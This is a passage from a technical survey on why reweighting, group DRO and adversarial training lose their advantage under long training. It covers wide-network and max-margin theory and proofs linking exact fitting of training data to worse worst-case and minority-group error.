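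### Wide networks and weight penalties

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but a very wide one behaves almost as if it were. Each parameter needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so a first-order approximation around the starting parameters $\theta_0$ stays accurate:

$$f_t(x) \approx f_0(x) + \langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \nabla_\theta f_0(x) \rangle.$$

This is a linear model whose input is the gradient $\nabla_\theta f_0(x)$ instead of $x$, so the span argument applies again. The inner product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Zhai and colleagues compare a reweighted network with an ERM network, both trained with squared loss. They prove that the two networks' outputs on any test input of length at most one eventually differ by an amount that shrinks at least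 as fast as $m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the width. Their proof bounds the approximation error throughout training, however long it lasts. To do this, they set the output layer's initial connection weights to zero, which repairs a flaw they found in an earlier proof.

The approximation holds the features $\nabla_\theta f_0(x)$ fixed, whereas real networks usually learn new features. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) finds that weighted and unweighted training also reach the same endpoint in a model without this restriction. The model replaces each training example's features with a freely adjustable vector, and these vectors are trained together with the last layer under squared loss. When some classes have ten times as many examples as others, the unweighted model learns to separate the large classes about 3.2 times as fast as the small ones. Weights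 inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the two speeds equal but do not change the final outputs.

A small convolutional network showed a similar pattern when trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without reweighting, it separated the two large classes by step 40 and the two small ones only at step 183. With reweighting, it was making balanced progress on all four by step 70. But the simplified model cannot process new images, so it explains the timing of learning but does not predict test accuracy.

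Adding a penalty on the parameters, $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$, to the loss makes the solution depend on the example weights, but Zhai and colleagues prove that the dependence is slight unless the penalty visibly interferes with fitting. If the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the network's outputs end within a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the unpenalized ERM network's, apart from an error that vanishes as the network gets wider. In the six-digit test, the three methods still converged together with $\mu = 0.1$ but stayed apart with $\mu = 10$, where the training loss no longer reached zero.

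In *STaR-DRO* (2026), a group-reweighting method tested on a three-billion-parameter Llama language model worked best with a sufficiently strong penalty.

### Classification

Classification networks usually minimize the logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy, rather than squared loss. For a correctly classified example with margin $m = y f(x)$, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. The parameters therefore grow without limit, so the question is which direction they converge to.

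For linear models, Xu, Ye and Ruan had already proved that the direction does not depend on the weights when the weights are fixed. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple explanation. Unweighted training on separable data converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point. Giving an example a weight of three is the same as including it three times, and duplicating a point does not move the maximum-margin boundary.

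Zhai and colleagues extend this result to weights that change during training. They again assume that each weight converges to a positive constant, but it is less clear here that group DRO satisfies this assumption. Logistic loss on separable data shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, so a group's losses over training can have an infinite sum, and the argument that the weights converge under squared loss no longer works. A weaker version of the theorem requires only that no weight goes to zero, but it also assumes that the training loss goes to zero and the direction converges.

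The result also doesn't carry over to wide networks with logistic loss, because the parameters go to infinity and leave the region where the linear approximation is accurate. Zhai and colleagues recover a version of it by adding a small penalty that keeps the parameters finite. The trained network then gives the same answer as a maximum-margin linearized network on every test input that the linearized network classifies with enough confidence. Their results therefore don't cover cross-entropy training of a deep network without a penalty, which is close to common practice. According to Wang and colleagues, Xu, Ye and Ruan showed that, under separability assumptions, importance weights fixed in advance also have no effect on nonlinear multilayer networks trained by gradient descent on losses such as cross-entropy. Group DRO's weights change during training, so that result doesn't establish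 which solution group DRO reaches.

### Adversarial training in wide networks

Fu and Wang apply the same linear approximation to adversarial training. To make the mathematics tractable, they replace the usual search within a fixed distance with an attack that moves the clean training image continuously up the gradient of the loss for a set time $S$. The rate of this movement, $\eta_i(t)$, controls the strength of the attack on example $i$ at training time $t$.

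With squared loss, the linearized network then has an exact formula. Write $X$ and $y$ for all the training inputs and labels together, and $\Theta$ for the NTK:

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) - \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\Big(I - e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\Big)\big(f_0(X) - y\big).$$

The attack enters only through the matrix $\Xi(t)$. In the infinite-width limit this matrix is diagonal, with entries

$$\Xi_i(t) = \int_0^t \exp\big(\kappa_i\,\eta_i(\tau)\,S\big)\, d\tau,$$

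where $\kappa_i$ measures how sensitive the network's output is to changes in image $i$. Without an attack, $\eta_i$ is zero, the integrand is one, and $\Xi_i(t)$ is simply $t$. An attack makes the entry grow faster. In both cases the matrix exponential tends to zero as training continues, leaving the same formula with no trace of the attack. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and regard it as the main cause of robust overfitting.

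Their equations also show why the conclusion is so close to that of Zhai and colleagues. The attack multiplies the residual on example $i$ by $w_i = \exp(\kappa_i \eta_i S)$, so the outputs on the clean training images follow

$$\frac{d}{dt} f_t(X) = -\Theta(X,X)\; \mathrm{diag}(w_1, \dots, w_n)\,\big(f_t(X) - y\big).$$

This is ordinary training with larger weights on easily attacked images. The assumptions also match those for group DRO. Fu and Wang require perturbations small enough to keep a certain matrix positive definite, which at infinite width means that no example's accumulated weight becomes negligible next to the largest. In this linearized setting, adversarial training is a reweighting method, and it reaches the solution of ordinary training for the same reason as group DRO.

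But the approximation makes an attack act much like a weight, because the attack only multiplies the clean residual by $w_i$. If $w_i$ is 3, the attack raises a residual of 0.5 to 1.5, but a residual of 0.01 only to 0.03. The attack follows a gradient proportional to the residual, so once the network fits a clean image exactly, the attack can't move the image at all. PGD still can, because the sizes of its random start and sign-based steps don't depend on how well the network fits the clean image.

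The linearized network also computes its parameter gradients at the clean images, so its updates stay in the span of those gradients. Fu and Wang justify this approximation by proving that, over any fixed training time, it becomes exact as the width of every layer, including the input, goes to infinity. They then let training time go to infinity in the linearized network. Zhai and colleagues' approximation holds for unlimited training time, so their result about where training ends up applies more directly to actual wide networks.

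Fu and Wang's experiments used 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacks of up to 8/255. The infinite-width network that corresponds to training without attacks had a robust accuracy of 2.8% with three fully connected layers and 1.3% to 3.5% in convolutional versions. Complete degeneration to that solution would therefore remove almost all robustness.

They also designed a method, Adv-NTK, that tunes the diagonal of $\Xi$ on held-out attacked images. This raised the three-layer figure to 23.5%, compared with 26.9% for adversarial training of a finite network of the same depth. Finite entries in $\Xi$ can therefore produce real robustness, which supports the formula's account of what early stopping preserves. The result does not show that adversarial training of ordinary networks ends with those entries at infinity.

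### What zero training loss implies

A model with zero loss on every clean training example minimizes the group DRO objective, whatever the group weights. Wang and colleagues credit Wen, Yu and Greiner with the general principle that, for convex problems, a solution with zero loss on every example is also optimal against an adversary that picks the weights. But such a model may not minimize the adversarial training objective, because its loss may be high a short distance from each image.

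Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, work out what this does to the endpoint of a linear classifier. They use an exponential loss and the exact worst perturbation at every step. If the attack radius $c$ is too small to prevent a linear classifier from separating the classes, the parameters converge in direction to the solution of

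$$\max_{\|\theta\|_2 = 1}\ \min_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_q \le c} y_i \langle \theta, x_i + \delta_i \rangle.$$

This is a maximum-margin classifier for the attacked data. Whether it differs from the ordinary one depends on how the attack measures distance. An $\ell_2$ attack lowers every margin by $c\|\theta\|_2$, which is the same for every $\theta$ of length one, so adversarial and ordinary training reach the same direction. On the training data, the ordinary solution already resists $\ell_2$ perturbations as well as any linear classifier can. An $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers every margin by $c\|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute parameters. At a fixed length, this reduction is larger for classifiers that spread their weight over many features.

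A small example shows the difference. Let the positive class contain the point $(0.8, 0.4)$ and the negative class its mirror image $(-0.8, -0.4)$, and let the attack change each coordinate by up to 0.7. The ordinary maximum-margin direction is $(2, 1)$, which gives the positive point a score of 2.0. The attack can lower that score by $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$, so the classifier gets both points wrong under attack. Adversarial training converges to the direction $(1, 0)$, which gives the positive point a score of 0.8, and the attack can lower that score by only 0.7.

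Adversarial training can reach this solution because its updates leave the span of the data. The clean points lie on a line through the origin, and ordinary or reweighted training from zero keeps the parameters on that line. Against a classifier with two positive parameters, the worst perturbation moves the positive point to $(0.1, -0.3)$, which is off the line. A training step on that point raises the first parameter and lowers the second. The adversarially trained classifier keeps its advantage over the ordinarily trained one even after unlimited training.

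Li and colleagues prove that when the attack is strong enough to make separation impossible, the parameters have a finite optimum, and that this optimum matches the solution of ordinary training with an explicit penalty on parameter size. The attack in effect supplies the kind of strong penalty that Zhai and colleagues found necessary for reweighted training to reach a different solution from ERM.

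### Predicted and observed losses

Taken at face value, both theorems predict that long training removes a method's entire advantage. Group DRO lost all or nearly all of its advantage on CelebA and MultiNLI, but kept about two thirds of it on Waterbirds. Adversarial training kept most of its advantage on CIFAR-10 and ended far more robust than would be expected of any network trained without attacks.

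Partial losses could just mean that training stopped before reaching the limit. For ordinary linear classification with an exponential loss, Li and colleagues cite a result that the distance from the final direction shrinks like $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps. Constants aside, halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. Group DRO on Waterbirds could therefore have fitted nearly all its training images and still be far from the endpoint it would share with ERM under the theorems. It could also be converging to a different solution, since the theorems don't cover its pretrained, finite-width network. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, draws the general lesson that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the data distribution changes, but Waterbirds is at least a partial exception.

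Longer training would not reconcile degeneration with robust overfitting, because the training error moves in the wrong direction. A network trained without attacks is generally vulnerable even on its own training images. If adversarial training were drifting toward that solution, its error on attacked training images should rise late in the run. Rice and colleagues found that this error fell while robust test accuracy declined. The theory avoids this conflict only because its attack weakens as the clean residual shrinks. In group-robust training, the training error agrees with the theorem, since ERM and group DRO both end with almost no error on the worst training group.

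One result suggests that fitting the data exactly may do harm whether or not training includes attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) study very wide networks trained without attacks to estimate a smooth function from noisy measurements. If training stops early, the networks' error under attack falls at the best possible rate as data accumulates, but if training continues until they fit the noise, that error diverges. Fu and Wang may still be right to connect late fitting with lost robustness, even if they are wrong that the attack's influence disappears.

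### Losses that preserve the effect of group weights

Zhai and colleagues' classification theorem depends on the shape of the loss, so a different loss may avoid its conclusion. Under an exponential loss, multiplying an example's loss by $w$ has the same effect as reducing its margin $m$ by a constant, since $w e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$. That constant becomes negligible as margins grow toward infinity. Wang and colleagues instead use a loss that falls like $1/m^\alpha$ at large margins. There, multiplying the loss by $w$ is equivalent to dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, which still matters however large the margins become.

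With $\alpha = 1$, the limiting direction minimizes $\sum_i w_i / m_i$ among parameters of length one. In the two-point example, this makes each margin proportional to the cube root of its weight, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give margins in a ratio of about 2.1 to 1. The new input $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ stays in the negative class however long training lasts. Under logistic loss, the margins would become equal and the input would end up in the positive class.

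Wang and colleagues analyze two clusters of points in a very high-dimensional space, where the larger class has $\tau$ times as many examples as the smaller. The cube root also explains why their classifier generalizes well when the weight on the smaller class is about $\tau^3$ instead of the usual $\tau$. For a tenfold imbalance, the weight should be about 1,000. Under their assumptions, the test error then goes to zero in large samples, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at least 1/8. In experiments with neural networks on CelebA and an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to nine percentage points of test accuracy.

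In *Importance Tempering*, Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) keep the exponential loss but move the group factor inside the exponent, replacing $w_g e^{-m}$ with $e^{-f_g m}$. They prove, for a broad class of deep networks, that training then favours solutions in which each example in group $g$ has a margin of at least $1/f_g$ on a common scale. Halving $f_g$ for a rare group doubles its required margin, even after the network fits the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), a study of last-layer retraining, describes a related remedy, the vector scaling loss, which multiplies and shifts the network's outputs by group-dependent amounts. Zhai and colleagues note that only the multiplication changes the solution that long training reaches.

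Lu and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the classes had a hundredth as many images as the rest. In networks they describe as fully trained, accuracy on the worst class was 21.5% with ERM, 33.2% with importance weighting and 57.2% with tempering.

Tempering without a strong penalty had worst-group accuracies of 88.7% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 75.9% on MultiNLI. Group DRO scored 2.7 points lower on Waterbirds, 0.8 lower on CelebA and 1.8 higher on MultiNLI. But the group DRO scores are identical to Sagawa and colleagues' results from short runs, so the comparison does not show how the two methods differ after long training. In a separate CelebA experiment, ERM and importance weighting needed early stopping to reach their best worst-group accuracy on held-out data, while tempered networks continued to benefit from longer training.

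## Proofs that fitting the training data exactly raises worst-case error

The theorems in the previous section describe which solution long training reaches, but not how that solution performs in the worst case on new data. Several proofs show that a model that fits its training data exactly does worse under attack, or on rare groups, than one that doesn't. For linear models, this can happen even when every training label is correct. But the extra error comes from different parts of the model in the proofs for attacks and the proofs for groups, and neither set of proofs implies the other.

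### Linear regression without label noise

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest case. Each input is a Gaussian vector with $d$ independent coordinates of variance one. Its label is exactly $\langle \theta^*, x \rangle$, where the true parameter vector $\theta^*$ has length one. Training involves no attacks. With fewer examples than dimensions ($n < d$), many parameter vectors fit every label, and gradient descent from zero reaches the shortest of them. Adding a ridge penalty $\lambda \|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss prevents an exact fit and has much the same effect as early stopping.

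At test time, an adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$. Donhauser and colleagues require $\langle \theta^*, \delta \rangle = 0$, so the perturbation never changes the correct answer. They call such perturbations consistent. The robust risk is the average squared error under the worst consistent perturbation, and the standard risk is the average squared error with no perturbation.

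The learned vector $\hat\theta$ has a part parallel to $\theta^*$ and a part orthogonal to it. Let $a$ be the distance between the parallel part and $\theta^*$, and $b$ the length of the orthogonal part. Without an attack, the model's error on an input is $e = \langle \hat\theta - \theta^*, x \rangle$, and the average of $e^2$ is $a^2 + b^2$. The adversary can't move the input along $\theta^*$, so the parallel part gives it nothing to exploit. Moving the input along the orthogonal part increases the size of the error by up to $\epsilon b$. The squared error becomes $(|e| + \epsilon b)^2$, and its average over Gaussian inputs is

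$$R_\epsilon = a^2 + (1 + \epsilon^2)\, b^2 + 2\epsilon \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; b\, \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}.$$

When $\epsilon = 0$, this is the standard risk, which weights the two errors equally. Under attack, the orthogonal error gets more weight because it measures how far the adversary can push the prediction.

Take two dimensions, a true vector of $(1, 0)$, and a single training input $(1, 1)$ with label 1. These are illustrative inputs, not results from the paper. Gradient descent from zero moves along the diagonal and ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$, the shortest vector that fits the label. Stopping early might leave it at $(0.4, 0.4)$, which predicts 0.8 instead of 1. At $\epsilon = 0.4$ the formula gives:

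| Learned vector | $a^2$ | $b^2$ | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5, 0.5)$, exact fit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| $(0.4, 0.4)$, stopped early | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The vector that stopped early is slightly worse on average and better under attack.

Donhauser and colleagues' theorem gives the exact limit of the robust risk for each $\lambda$ as $d$ and $n$ grow in a fixed ratio. Differentiating that limit at $\lambda = 0$ shows why some penalty always helps when $d > n$. To first order, a small penalty leaves the standard risk unchanged but lowers the orthogonal error, so the robust risk falls for any $\epsilon > 0$.

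The benefit can be small, however. With twice as many dimensions as examples and $\epsilon = 0.4$, the formula gives a robust risk of 0.77 for the exact fit and 0.75 for a near-optimal penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$. Some of the benefit also comes from making predictions smaller. With eight times as many dimensions as examples, the exact fit has a robust risk of 1.09, compared with 1.00 for a model that always predicts zero.

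### Linear classifiers trained under attack

Shrinking all of a linear classifier's parameters by the same factor doesn't change its predictions, so classification tests whether the effect is more than shrinkage. The classification setting is also closer to robust overfitting, because Donhauser and colleagues include attacks in training. They use logistic loss, a ridge penalty with weight $\lambda$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, and the true classifier depends only on the first of $d$ features. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier for the attacked data. Li and colleagues found that adversarial training without a penalty approaches the same classifier.

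In a simulation of a linear model with 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, weakening the penalty eventually brought accuracy on attacked training examples to 100%. Weakening it further kept raising both the standard and the robust test error. Running gradient descent for more steps without a penalty produced the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the standard test error fell slightly while the robust test error rose, so the linear model reproduces only part of what happens in deep networks.

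The attacks can add label noise, because an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can carry an input across the true boundary. In this simulation, even the true classifier would get about 8% of the attacked training examples wrong. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the training with consistent perturbations, which never cross the boundary. The robust test error was similar, and it was still higher without a penalty than with the best penalty.

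Their theorem for this setting gives the limits of both errors in terms of the solution to a small optimization problem. The formulas are too complicated to compare directly, so they show the advantage of a penalty only when solved numerically. The numerical solutions agree closely with simulations.

The reason for the advantage is still a conjecture. As the previous section explained, $\ell_\infty$ attacks do more damage to classifiers that spread their weight over many features. With a strong penalty, training mostly raises the average margin, which requires only a few features. With a weak penalty, it raises the smallest margin. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so raising every margin requires weight on many features. In the simulations, the spread of the weights and the robust error rose together.

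This explanation implies that wrong training labels could lower robust error. If enough labels are wrong, no classifier can fit them all under attack, so training can't reach the maximum-margin solution. Donhauser and colleagues tested this by flipping labels and found that a moderate number of wrong labels lowered the robust error of unpenalized training. A well-chosen penalty still did better, and they don't recommend adding wrong labels.

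They also looked for the effect in neural networks with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To remove mislabelled and ambiguous images, they first trained networks of three widths and discarded every image that any of the three took more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained on 2,000 of the remaining images with plain stochastic gradient descent and attacked only the test images. Robust accuracy was still clearly higher with early stopping than at the end of training. This extends the regression result to small networks trained without attacks, though some noise may have remained in the filtered images.

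### Wrong labels as a cause of vulnerability

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that wrong labels can make any classifier that fits its training set vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also identified mislabelled images in two real datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Suppose that $k$ small balls of radius $\rho$ cover a share $c_1$ of the data distribution. Each ball contains inputs of only one true class and has probability at least $c_2/k$. Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$. If the number of training examples is at least

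$$\frac{k}{\eta\, c_2} \log \frac{k}{\delta},$$

then with probability $1 - \delta$ every ball contains a mislabelled training example. An adversary that can move inputs a distance of $2\rho$ can move any input in a ball onto that example, where a classifier with zero training error gives the wrong answer. The error under attack is therefore at least $c_1$.

If 100 equally likely balls cover the whole distribution and 1% of labels are wrong, about 76,000 training examples are enough to give a 95% probability that the attack succeeds on every input. The classifier could still be right on almost every unperturbed input, because its mistakes could be confined to the mislabelled points.

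The theorem is less informative about photographs. Two photographs of the same class usually differ by much more than an attack can change, so covering the distribution would take an enormous number of tiny balls. Sanyal and colleagues say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than fitted label noise alone would explain.

Their experiments nevertheless support part of the account. When they assigned random labels to a growing share of MNIST, error under attack rose much faster than ordinary test error. In a simpler task built from two digit images plus random noise, the network fitted the correctly labelled examples before the mislabelled ones. Attacks then succeeded more often, and most of the attacked inputs lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's last-layer features.

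They also found that adversarial training fits slightly fewer wrong labels than ordinary training. After they randomized 15% of the MNIST labels, an ordinary network fitted the entire training set, while an adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had randomized labels. But about 9,000 images had randomized labels, so the adversarially trained network must have fitted most of them, and label noise could still do considerable damage.

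### A lower bound for every exact fit

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a related result for regression in a fixed number of dimensions. Instead of analyzing one training method, they give a lower bound on the error under attack of any model whose predictions lie within $\delta$ of every training label. Compared with the best possible error of an unrestricted model, the bound contains one extra term:

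$$\int \mathbb{E} \max_{i:\, \|X_i - x\| \le r} \big(|\xi_i| - \delta\big)_+^2 \, dx.$$

Here $r$ is the reach of the attack and $\xi_i$ is the noise in the $i$-th label. The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The adversary moves the input to the training point within reach that has the noisiest label, because the model has to reproduce that noise to within $\delta$.

With a larger training set, an attack can reach more noisy labels. If 1,000 inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the attack can move an input by 0.01, it can reach about 20 training points, and the largest noise among them is typically about 2.1 standard deviations. With 10,000 inputs, it can reach about 200 points, and the largest noise is typically about 2.9 standard deviations. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. The noise term becomes negligible if the model is allowed to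 miss each label by a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$.

Some methods that fit the training data exactly achieve the best possible rate of learning when there is no attack. Peng and Yang compared one of them with a smoother method, local polynomial regression, on 80 noisy measurements of a cubic curve. Without an attack, the median squared error was 0.093 for the exact fit and 0.072 for the smoother method. When an adversary could move inputs by 0.05 on an interval of length 4, the error rose to 0.827 for the exact fit and 0.158 for the smoother method.

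The bound holds however the model was trained, so it also applies to adversarial training that fits every label this closely. But it concerns squared error, whereas robust overfitting is usually a loss of classification accuracy. If the labels contain no noise, the extra term is zero.

That last point seems to conflict with Donhauser and colleagues' result. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, take a similar position for linear regression. In their high-dimensional setting, the standard risk of the shortest exact fit goes to zero as data accumulates, but its robust risk goes to infinity unless the label noise is very small. They argue that without noise an exact fit is always robust, because the learned vector is a projection of the true one and so can't be longer. They describe the effect in Donhauser and colleagues' work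 as mild.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as harm. Hao and Zhang call a model robust if its error under attack stays bounded, and the noiseless exact fit meets that standard. Donhauser and colleagues compare that fit with a penalized model, which does somewhat better. The difference between 0.77 and 0.75 in the earlier example fits both descriptions. Exact fitting can be disastrous under attack when the labels are noisy, but in regression without noise it raises error only by a limited amount.

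### Wide networks trained without attacks

Peng and Yang's bound compares final models, whereas Hou and colleagues follow the error over training. Their early-stopping guarantee and their proof that the error of an exact fit diverges, both described in the previous section, give training times under continuous gradient descent. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the guarantee applies at time $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$, where $s$ measures the smoothness of the true function. The divergence proof applies from time $n^{1+6/d}$ onward, provided that the number of training points within the adversary's reach also grows. With 1,000 examples, ten dimensions and $s = 5.5$, the two times are about 37 and 63,000. The theory does not determine when the error starts to rise between these times.

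In the experiments, error under attack fell and then rose during training. It rose sharply for one-dimensional data but levelled off for five-dimensional data and for a dataset on diabetes progression. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten noisy points, illustrates the problem. At the best stopping time, its output was a smooth curve close to the true function. By the end of training, the curve had sharp peaks at the noisy points.

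Fitting noisy labels with narrow spikes can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Hou and colleagues prove this for a modified kernel designed to fit each noisy label with a very thin spike. As data accumulates, its standard risk goes to zero, but its risk under attack diverges because the adversary can move inputs onto the spikes. Clean test error would therefore not reveal that robustness was getting worse, much as clean accuracy did not in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. But the networks in this theory never train on attacked inputs, so the similarity does not show that fitted noise caused the decline in robustness on CIFAR-10.

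### Why a large linear model memorizes the minority

For groups, the comparable proof comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, who designed it to explain why wider networks did worse on rare groups in their image experiments. Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either 1 or −1, and three kinds of features:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{\text{core}}), \quad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}), \quad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N} I_N\big).$$

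In the majority groups $a = y$, and in the minority groups $a = -y$. The $N$ noise features carry no information about the label, but they let the model memorize training examples. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. Adding a multiple of one training example's noise vector to the model's weights changes that example's score and almost no other, so the model can correct a mistake on one training example without learning anything that helps on new ones.

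When a model can fit every training example, ordinary and reweighted training both converge to the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least one. Memorizing an example makes the vector longer, so the solution tends to memorize as little as possible.

A simplified calculation shows that minimising the length of the weight vector favours the spurious feature. Suppose there are 950 majority and 50 minority examples, the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal with length one, the spurious feature has no noise, and the core feature has variance one. A weight of one on the spurious feature gives every majority example the required margin of 1, but each minority example has a margin of −1 and needs a correction of 2. Each correction adds 4 to the squared length, so the total is $1 + 50 \times 4 = 201$. A classifier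 that uses the core feature instead has to correct examples in every group, because that feature is noisy. Its squared length is about 460 even with the best weight on the core feature.

| Majority and minority examples | Spurious feature and memorization | Core feature and memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 950 and 50 | 201 or less | about 460 |
| 500 and 500 | at least 1,000 | about 460 |
| 50 and 50 | at least 100 | about 47 |

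The first row favours the spurious feature, and the two balanced rows favour the core feature. These figures are illustrative and omit classifiers that use both features, which the full proof has to cover.

The proof requires much more extreme conditions. The majority must outnumber the minority by at least 2,000 to 1, with at least 100 minority examples. The core feature must have variance at least 1 and the spurious feature variance at most $1/(16 \log(100\, n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples. With the smallest permitted dataset, the limit on the spurious feature's variance is about 0.004, so the spurious feature must be at least roughly 270 times as informative as the core feature, measured by the ratio of their variances. The proof also places an upper limit on $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, which keeps the weight norm needed for memorization high.

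Under these conditions, a model with enough noise features misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, which is worse than guessing. A reweighted model without noise features can't memorize. Its worst-group error is below one quarter in large samples when the majority fraction is at the threshold, $\sigma^2_{\text{core}} = 1$ and the spurious feature has no noise. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. In the simulations described earlier, larger models already did worse at a ratio of 9 to 1.

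The theory also explains why discarding majority examples can work when reweighting doesn't. Reweighting leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged, but discarding examples reduces how much a classifier based on the core feature would have to memorize (last row of the table). To test this on CelebA, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training data, with groups of equal size. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with more than 60% for large networks trained on all the data with reweighting.

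They point out that the analysis assumes the model relies on the spurious feature because that feature is less noisy. In real images, a background might instead be easier to learn because it requires a simpler function, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Whether one theorem could cover attacks and groups

Donhauser and colleagues mention test data with many examples from minority groups as another case where standard risk is not enough, but they prove nothing about group DRO. Their analysis does cover distribution shifts that move the average input by a small vector orthogonal to $\theta^*$. Such a shift moves every input in the same direction, so it can't represent swapping the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which would move waterbirds towards land and landbirds towards water.

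An adversary that chooses a different perturbation for each example could represent the change from majority to minority group. In the linear model for groups, this change moves an example's spurious feature by about 2 and leaves the core feature alone, so it is a consistent perturbation in Donhauser and colleagues' sense. Robust risk against an adversary allowed perturbations of that size would therefore account for the minority groups too. But the same adversary could also exploit every noise feature, so the resulting bound on group error could be far too pessimistic. The regression and classification theorems also assume independent input features, so there is no spurious correlation for the model to learn.

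Two classifiers can rank in opposite orders under the two kinds of worst case. In the example with 950 and 50 training points, the closest points lie about 0.07 from the boundary of the classifier that uses the spurious feature and about 0.05 from the boundary of the one that uses the core feature. The first classifier fails on minority groups, but it is harder to attack on its training points with $\ell_2$ perturbations. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training with a small enough $\ell_2$ attack converges to the ordinary maximum-margin direction, so it wouldn't make this model rely any less on the spurious feature.

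Weight on the noise features is harmful under attack because an adversary can push inputs in those directions. In the group setting, the same weight has almost no effect on new examples, because their noise is nearly orthogonal to the training noise. The harm there comes from weight on the spurious feature, which memorization lets the model keep while still fitting every training example.

Label noise isn't a common cause either, because every label in the group model is correct. But noise in the core feature plays a similar role. With variance one, the core feature points to the wrong class for about 16% of examples, and a classifier that relies on it has to memorize them as if they were mislabeled. In both settings, an exact fit means fitting details that don't carry over to new data. The shortest solution fits them through weights that an adversary can exploit in the adversarial setting,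 and by relying on a spurious feature in the group model.

The proofs also differ in what they can explain about training curves. In Donhauser and colleagues' regression model, robust risk starts to rise before the model fits its data exactly. Rice and colleagues likewise found that robust test accuracy falls while the model still makes errors on the training data. Donhauser and colleagues leave a formal proof for early stopping to future work. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues compare models with and without the capacity to memorize, so their theorem can't predict when during a training run group DRO begins to lose accuracy.

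## Experiments on what networks fit late in training

The proofs in the previous section link worst-case error to exact fitting, but they can't show which details of a real dataset a deep network fits late in training. To find those details in adversarial training, researchers change the labels, the training images, the learning rate or the attack, and check whether robust overfitting still occurs. For group-robust training, the most informative experiments keep a trained network's internal features and replace only its last layer.

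### Random labels and hard examples

A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, which makes memorization easy to detect. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained a Wide ResNet against attacks of up to 8/255.

TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, but standard PGD training failed to converge, although both methods fit the true labels almost perfectly. Changing the network, the optimizer, the number of attack steps or the perturbation size did not make PGD training converge. The results differ because TRADES adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack to an ordinary loss on clean images, so the network can memorize the clean images first. In the first 25 epochs of TRADES training, accuracy on clean training images rose while robust accuracy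 did not.

PGD training has to fit attacked images from the start, and the attacks change whenever the weights do. Dong and colleagues prove that a change in the weights can alter the PGD gradient by up to $2\epsilon K$ more than it alters the gradient on clean images, where $K$ limits how fast the loss gradient changes as the image changes. Even a tiny weight update can therefore change the next gradient abruptly. When they started with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the attacked loss, PGD training fit the random labels too, which shows that the network had enough capacity and the obstacle was optimization.

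When the training labels are true, they attribute robust overfitting to hard examples. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and the worst perturbation of such an image may warrant an uncertain prediction. The training target still puts all the probability on the original class, so fitting it resembles fitting a wrong label. This label noise comes from the attack, unlike the mislabelled images that Sanyal and colleagues found in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

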